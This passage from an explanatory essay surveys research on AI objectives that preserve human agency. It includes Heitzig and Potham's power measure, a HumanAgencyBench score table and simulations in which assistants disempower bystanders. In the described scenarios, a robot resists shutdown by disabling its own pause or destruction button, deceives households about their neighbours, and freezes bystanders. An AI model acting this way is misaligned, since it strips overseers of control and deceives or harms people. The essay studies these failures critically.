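In a small grid-world demonstration, a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without being told where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their objective would favour in other situations. If a person errs 10% of the time, the robot might ask for confirmation twice before obeying. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would lose its help for good. It might even disable its pause button if it estimated that its help was very empowering, so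 a robot that overestimated its usefulness could be hard to switch off.

They acknowledge that the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when this helped those people reach their goals. In a drought, for instance, it could exaggerate how much water the neighbours were saving so that every household saved more and the water didn't run out. They suggest a penalty for gaps between how people expect others to behave and how they actually do. This would cover lies about the neighbours, but not about other things, such as the reservoir.

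Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from axioms. One axiom is that adding an all-powerful person should not change the total. The paper leaves testing at scale to a companion paper.

### Scoring chatbots on agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for six behaviours that should support users' agency, because nobody can list every goal a user could pursue. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies of 25 models by deducting points for specific faults.

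| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24% | 0–81% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Following an unusual value the user holds | 42% | 15–67% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the message | 40% | 13–85% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% | 2–81% |
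| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% | 9–62% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a partner or adviser | 33% | 9–94% |

The highest overall scores were 54.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53.4% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 52.7% for GPT-5 with extended thinking. Newer models did not always score higher. On social boundaries, for example, the Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, while the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%. The newest of the 25 models dates from August 2025, so current models may score much higher or lower.

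Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest on value manipulation, averaging 25%. In these tests, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and a conventional benefit like money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money. Most definitions would treat openly mentioning how much money is at stake as giving a reason rather than as manipulation. Each test is also a single message, so it can't detect gradual influence.

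The test of deferring decisions raises the worry that an agency-preserving assistant would withhold useful advice. In this test, the user asks the assistant to make a decision for them and gives a reason, such as stress. The typical reply hesitated and then recommended something, which might be what a tired person choosing between two jobs needs. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and say developers should not train models to maximise the scores. They had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha between each rater and the average of the others was only 0.32, so people differ a good deal about what supports agency.

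### Whose doors?

An assistant can give one person more options by leaving another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to work together. They tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted randomly.

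Assistants trained to empower the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on which actions the assistant could take. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. The rate reached 96% when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it did when the bystander moved near the user. Some assistants did harm by doing nothing, leaving a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not help the user.

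Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum weights both people equally, which seems fair for colleagues sharing meeting rooms but less fair when a robot assists a disabled person in a crowded corridor. The measure provides no way to choose other weights.

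### From agency to a definition of manipulation

The hallway example tests whether any of these measures amounts to a definition of manipulation. The table covers the case in which the woman wanted each room equally often at first, believes what she hears, and afterwards divides her choices evenly among the doors she still uses.

| What happens | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
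|---|---|---|---|
| Someone locks two doors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A chatbot falsely says that two doors are locked | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A chatbot talks her out of wanting two rooms by shaming her | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| A chatbot truthfully warns her that two rooms are flooded | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Locking the doors restricts her without manipulating her, yet it is the only act that lowers all three numbers. Effective empowerment does not distinguish between the lie, the shaming and the warning, so training on it would discourage the warnings that a defensive system is supposed to give. Heitzig and Potham's measure distinguishes the lie from the warning if its model of her behaviour includes her beliefs, because after the lie she wouldn't try two of the doors even if she wanted what was behind them.

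That suggests defining manipulation by a system as making someone less able to reach goals they might have by changing how they would pursue those goals, while leaving their options as they were. This is close to Raz's view that manipulation corrupts the way people choose. The definition would cover the companion app's open plea, since a user who wants to sleep can still close the app but is less likely to. It would also cover honest mistakes, but not the lie about the neighbours' water.

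The definition would not cover the shaming, because the woman could still enter either room if she came to want to. As a remedy in their simulation, Mitelut and colleagues set a hard limit on how far a system may lower the value someone places on an option, and this limit would cover the shaming. But it would also stop a chatbot from talking a smoker out of cigarettes, as would the constrained objectives for people whose preferences change. To allow the warning and prohibit the shaming, a developer would have to judge what the chatbot said to her, because both leave her with the same options and the same number of bits.
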